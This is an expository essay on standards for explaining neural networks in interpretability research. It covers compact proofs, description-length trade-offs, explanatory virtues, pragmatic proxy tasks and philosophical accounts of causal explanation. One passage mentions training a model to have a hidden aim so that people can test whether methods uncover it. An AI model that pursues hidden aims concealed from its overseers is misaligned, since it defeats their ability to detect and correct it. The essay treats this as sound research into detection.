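A proof can cover every combination of components without describing what each one does. Suppose E is on when a score is above zero. Without A, the score starts at −3, and each of 25 other components can add at most 0.1, regardless of the input and the other components. Together they can add at most 2.5, so the score never rises above −0.5. Therefore, none of the more than 33 million combinations of those components can turn E on without A.

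The argument needs only one fact about each component, but it has to cover all of them, because an omitted component could provide the missing route. This purpose therefore comes closest to requiring a complete causal account. In large networks, limits of this kind tend to be too loose to prove much, since small uncertainties can grow from layer to layer.

### Trading detail against coverage

Researchers can measure the trade-off between detail and coverage with description length, the number of bits needed to state something. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, divide the cost of describing a model's behaviour into two terms:

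L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation)

The last term is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation wherever it is wrong. Suppose a model answers yes or no to 1,000 prompts, and three rules predict its answers. If we know how many exceptions a rule has, we can identify them with log₂(N) bits, where N is the number of ways to choose that many prompts from 1,000. The rule lengths in this example are invented.

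| Rule | Length of the rule | Exceptions | Cost of correcting them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 20 bits | 50 | 282 bits | 302 bits |
| Moderate | 50 bits | 10 | 78 bits | 128 bits |
| Exact | 200 bits | 0 | 0 bits | 200 bits |

The moderate rule has the lowest total, but Gauderis and colleagues let the user set a limit on error and look for the shortest explanation that meets it, rather than simply minimising the total. That explanation is the crude rule if the user tolerates errors on 5% of prompts, the moderate rule if the user tolerates 1%, and the exact rule if the user tolerates none.

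They also require enough detail to reconstruct each component the explanation describes, within the chosen tolerance. Otherwise, someone could describe a component as "a mathematical function", which is true but useless. The user can measure errors on ordinary inputs, on inputs for one task, or under interventions. The length of an explanation also depends on its audience, because an expert can understand a shorter description.

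Description length weights every exception equally. Listing ten exceptions takes 78 bits whether they are all harmless or include the one prompt on which the model does something dangerous. Someone who wants to rule out that behaviour can't rely on a short description length.

In *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, Franklin-Hall proposes a different trade-off, in which the best explanation cites the causes that do most to make the event stable, using as little detail as possible.

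Others prefer a list of good qualities to a single score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with two published explanations of how the same model solves an algorithmic task. Both seemed valid, but the mechanisms they describe are inconsistent. To choose in such cases, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend explanatory virtues, which they define as signs that an explanation is true. These include:

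- accuracy, the probability that the explanation gives to the data used to develop it;
- fruitfulness, the probability it gives to data collected later;
- conciseness, a short description length;
- being hard to vary, which means that no small edit to the explanation would increase log(accuracy) − complexity.

Fruitfulness is a plausible sign of truth, because an explanation that fits the original data by luck will probably fail on new data. Conciseness is a less convincing sign, since training can produce a messy mechanism whose true description is long.

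Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs especially promising. These use an understanding of a network's mechanism to prove a minimum level of performance without checking every input separately. Such a proof covers inputs that nobody has tested, so it suits claims that something is absent better than a list of experimental results. But a guarantee that a model is right 95% of the time would still allow a rare and harmful exception.

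### Judging an explanation by its usefulness

In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed a more pragmatic approach to interpretability. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose proxy tasks where success would help with some ultimate goal, and measure progress by results on those tasks. For example, they might train a model to have a hidden aim and test whether a method helps people discover it. A method can then succeed even without a full explanation of the model. This avoids rewarding researchers for explanations that look good but are useless.

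Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Ablating A would pass a test with only prompts like prompt 1 and fail on prompt 2. They cite earlier findings that edits to models fail when someone rephrases the question, and that probes, which read information from activations, fail when the inputs change. They want researchers to state the assumptions under which a result should carry over to new cases.

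Advocates of the pragmatic approach could respond by using more varied proxy tasks, and Joshi and colleagues accept that practical success may be enough for exploratory work. Their own remedy also has limits. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them without further assumptions. Researchers have to check whether the data meet the conditions for separating such concepts, just as pragmatists have to check whether a proxy resembles the real task.

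The pragmatic approach therefore works best for prediction and control, where people can keep testing whether a method works. It is weakest for claims that a network lacks something, because however many tests a method passes, the network may still contain a route that none of them activated.

### Does this make explanation a matter of taste?

The right amount of detail depends on someone's purpose because the purpose determines which question to ask, but an explanation isn't correct just because someone likes it. An engineer's wish for a simple fix doesn't change whether ablating A turns E off on prompt 2, which is a fact about the network.

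Woodward accepts that our interests influence which result we want to explain, and thinks every theory of explanation has to allow this. In his view, once we have chosen the result, the world determines which variables are conditionally irrelevant to it. Potochnik thinks researchers' interests also determine which pattern of causes to highlight. But she requires explanations to be adequate, so researchers can't give a cause more explanatory importance than its causal role justifies.

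It is harder to decide how much error to tolerate. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, on The Brains Blog, David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo imagine that one brand of cigarette causes slightly more lung cancer than others. Someone who wants to avoid cancer should not smoke any brand, so they would pay nothing extra to learn about the difference. Leaving out the brand loses causal information, but none that would change this person's decision. A regulator deciding which brands to ban might need that information.

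In his reply on The Brains Blog, Woodward doubts that there is one objectively correct way to balance such losses against simplicity. If he is right, two people with the same general purpose may reasonably choose different levels of detail. But once they state how much loss they will accept, whether an explanation stays within that limit is a matter of fact. For the 1,000 prompts, the moderate rule meets a 1% limit on errors and the crude rule doesn't.

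Researchers could still choose a purpose after the test to suit the explanation they have. For example, someone whose circuit fails on new prompts might say they meant to explain only the old ones. Stating the behaviour, the range of inputs and the tolerated error before running the test would prevent this.
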